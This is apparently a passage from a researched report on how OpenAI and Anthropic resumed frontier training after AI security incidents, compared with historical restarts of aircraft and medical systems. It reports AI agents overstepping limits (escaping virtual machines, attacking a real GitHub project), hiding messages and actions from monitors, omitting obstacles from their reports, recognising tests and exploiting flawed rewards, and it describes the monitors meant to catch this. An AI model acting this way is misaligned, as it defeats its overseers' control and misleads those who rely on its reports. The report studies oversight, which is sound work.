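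This time, OpenAI had teams of its own AI agents attack the environment before it resumed training. The agents escaped from virtual machines, found previously unknown software flaws, and passed each other messages by manipulating a processor's memory cache. OpenAI fixed these problems and concluded that the agents had found no route to the internet they "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors", according to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company resumed training on 1 October without live internet access, and the models practise on a stored copy of part of the web instead.

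OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had published weaknesses they found during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

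During the September pause, OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within its authorization or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

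GPT-6.1's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates it about level with the original Astra on most alignment tests. But it is more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, shows more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests is better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Concern about honest reporting was one of the two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have found that the new model reports more honestly than GPT-6.1 did, but it reports less honestly than the original Astra, which customers already had.

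### Anthropic's partial resumption

Anthropic had stopped and restarted part of its work before it discovered its models' break-ins. For about a month from April, it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments because some of them rewarded cheating. It flagged over 10% of the environments and reinstated them only after repairs. Even so, reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use.

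In the same period Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set each team "strict exit criteria" for returning to its old job. Most teams had met theirs by early summer. In July Anthropic found the break-ins, in evaluations run by an outside partner. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the spring's work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

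After the discovery, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and took higher-risk training environments out of use for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed both kinds of evaluation and most of the training. Some high-risk environments were still on hold pending a manual review or a better monitor.

The main change was a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious. It blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person, which is faster than OpenAI's allowance of up to an hour. Outside testers must now let the model try to escape its environment under supervision before an evaluation begins, and must also confirm that the exercise is solvable. In September Anthropic reported that its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its past incidents.

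During the pause, Anthropic removed some environments but evidently didn't stop training as a whole. It completed three training runs between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, a summary of a METR report.

Outside checks on Anthropic have so far covered its models more than its decision to resume. In October AISI and Anthropic published analyses of the July test in which Mythos 5 attacked a real open-source project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model started the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. AISI found that Mythos 5 often carried on after being told its target was a real person with no part in the test. Better isolation would protect that person, but it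 would not make the model less likely to attempt an attack.

METR is also investigating the break-ins, under an agreement that initially ran for eight weeks and allows Anthropic's staff to share confidential information. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that METR's researchers would have the same kind of access as employees. METR's separate report of 5 November, on the speed of Anthropic's research, illustrates a limit of such reviews. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving its more detailed estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR takes no payment from the companies but accepts access to their models.

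### Where things stand in December 2026

Neither company has announced a general halt. The latest detailed account, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), dates from 24 November. OpenAI is training frontier models without internet access and has released GPT-6.2, but is still withholding GPT-6.1. Anthropic has delayed a stage of training to strengthen security. In November it said it had temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access, a kind of test it had allowed again in August, with conditions.

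Employees of both companies told Axios that unreleased models had become harder to control in internal tests, and that some might never reach the public. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until developers can reliably control them. Both companies have commercial reasons to continue. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion when it released GPT-6.2, and Anthropic was days from its stock market debut.

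### Which resumption criteria are public?

The FAA published the most detail about its conditions for resuming. Its 2020 order listed the software, wiring, tests and training required before each aircraft could carry passengers, though much of Boeing's technical evidence stayed confidential. California's regulator said it had given Cruise the steps for getting its permits back, but did not list them in its announcement.

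The AI developers have mostly published what they changed, and much less about how good the results had to be:

| Decision | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | The new safeguards and a summary of the replays | The pass mark for restoring access |
| OpenAI's largest training run | Rules for isolation and monitoring | How much evidence of alignment was enough |
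| OpenAI's October restart | The type of attack test and its main findings | What would justify reconnecting training to the internet |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The two areas where it fell short | The scores it needed for release |
| Anthropic's evaluations and training | Practices for outside testers, and what was still paused | The exit criteria for its teams |

On the third row, Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI has promised to wait for better safeguards but hasn't described them. A company can have reason to keep some details secret, since a precise account of what its monitors miss would help attackers, but that doesn't explain why it can't publish a failure rate. Without one, outsiders can confirm that OpenAI ran a test but not that the model passed it.

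OpenAI is moving towards a more formal process. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it calls full safety cases an aspiration for now. According to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI had by October made attacks by its own agents part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can proceed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that the company requires a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before public release. An internal advisory group may examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees it. All these reviewers belong to OpenAI or to the foundation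 that controls it.

### What separates the resumptions that held?

| Resumption | Who decided | Main evidence | Authority returned | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, 1985 | AECL and the clinics | An untested theory about a switch | All of it | Four overdoses |
| 737 MAX, 2018 (never grounded) | FAA | An estimate that relied on pilots | All of it | A second crash |
| 737 MAX, 2020 | FAA, then other regulators | 20 months of review and testing | Less, within fixed limits | No known crash involving MCAS |
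| Cruise, 2024 | Cruise | Recalled software and an outside inquiry | Driving with a person at the wheel | Closure for commercial reasons |
| OpenAI's long-running model | OpenAI | A small set of replays | Limited internal use | No serious problem reported by 20 July |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI | Smaller training runs and new controls | The largest run | Another escape in 23 days |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | OpenAI | Attacks by its own agents | Training without the internet | Too early to tell |
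| Anthropic, August 2026 | Anthropic | Searches of transcripts and attacks on its own test environments | Evaluations and most training | Further restrictions in November |

The organisations differed most clearly in how widely they looked for problems before resuming. AECL repaired a switch, but software caused the next overdoses. The FAA corrected the pilots' instructions, but the sensor and MCAS failed again. Anthropic spent the spring on training environments and internal security, but the problem was in evaluations. Each organisation worked hard on the part it suspected and left alone something else that could do the same harm. The utility would make this mistake if it removed the agent's permission to change the pressure limit but left it able to change 591 other settings it doesn't need to change.

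Bringing the system back with less authority also seems to help. The new MCAS can still fail, but it can no longer overpower the pilots. OpenAI's decision to train without internet access is similar because it doesn't depend on the model having improved. But its agents found ways out during the attack tests, so the barrier is less certain than a mechanical limit.

The effect of independent approval is harder to judge. In the one resumption with a long good record, any of several regulators could have refused approval. But the FAA had the same power in 2018 and let the aircraft fly, relying on an assumption about pilots that nobody had properly tested. The AI cases provide no comparison because no outsider could have blocked a restart.

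Eight decisions are too few to support a firm rule. Suppose six of them had clear outcomes, and someone looked for a yes-or-no feature that every success had and every failure lacked. A feature assigned by coin toss would fit all six cases one time in 64. Someone who considered 20 such features, a number any reader of accident reports could easily think of, would have about a 27% chance of finding at least one that fitted perfectly by luck.

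The cases are also skewed towards failures. Investigators write long reports about resumptions that end in a crash, while an organisation that restarts a machine without further trouble usually publishes nothing. Hundreds of restarts as careless as AECL's may have gone unreported because the fault didn't return. The utility can use the comparison to help decide what to check before a restart, but not to estimate how likely a restart is to fail.

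The recent cases have had very little time to go wrong. By 1 December, 61 days had passed since OpenAI's latest restart. If no further escape had occurred by then, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no other knowledge would give a 14% chance (61/426) of getting through the following year without one. OpenAI knows more than that observer and may be justified in expecting better odds. People outside the company cannot check this, because OpenAI has not published most of the evidence that would raise the figure.
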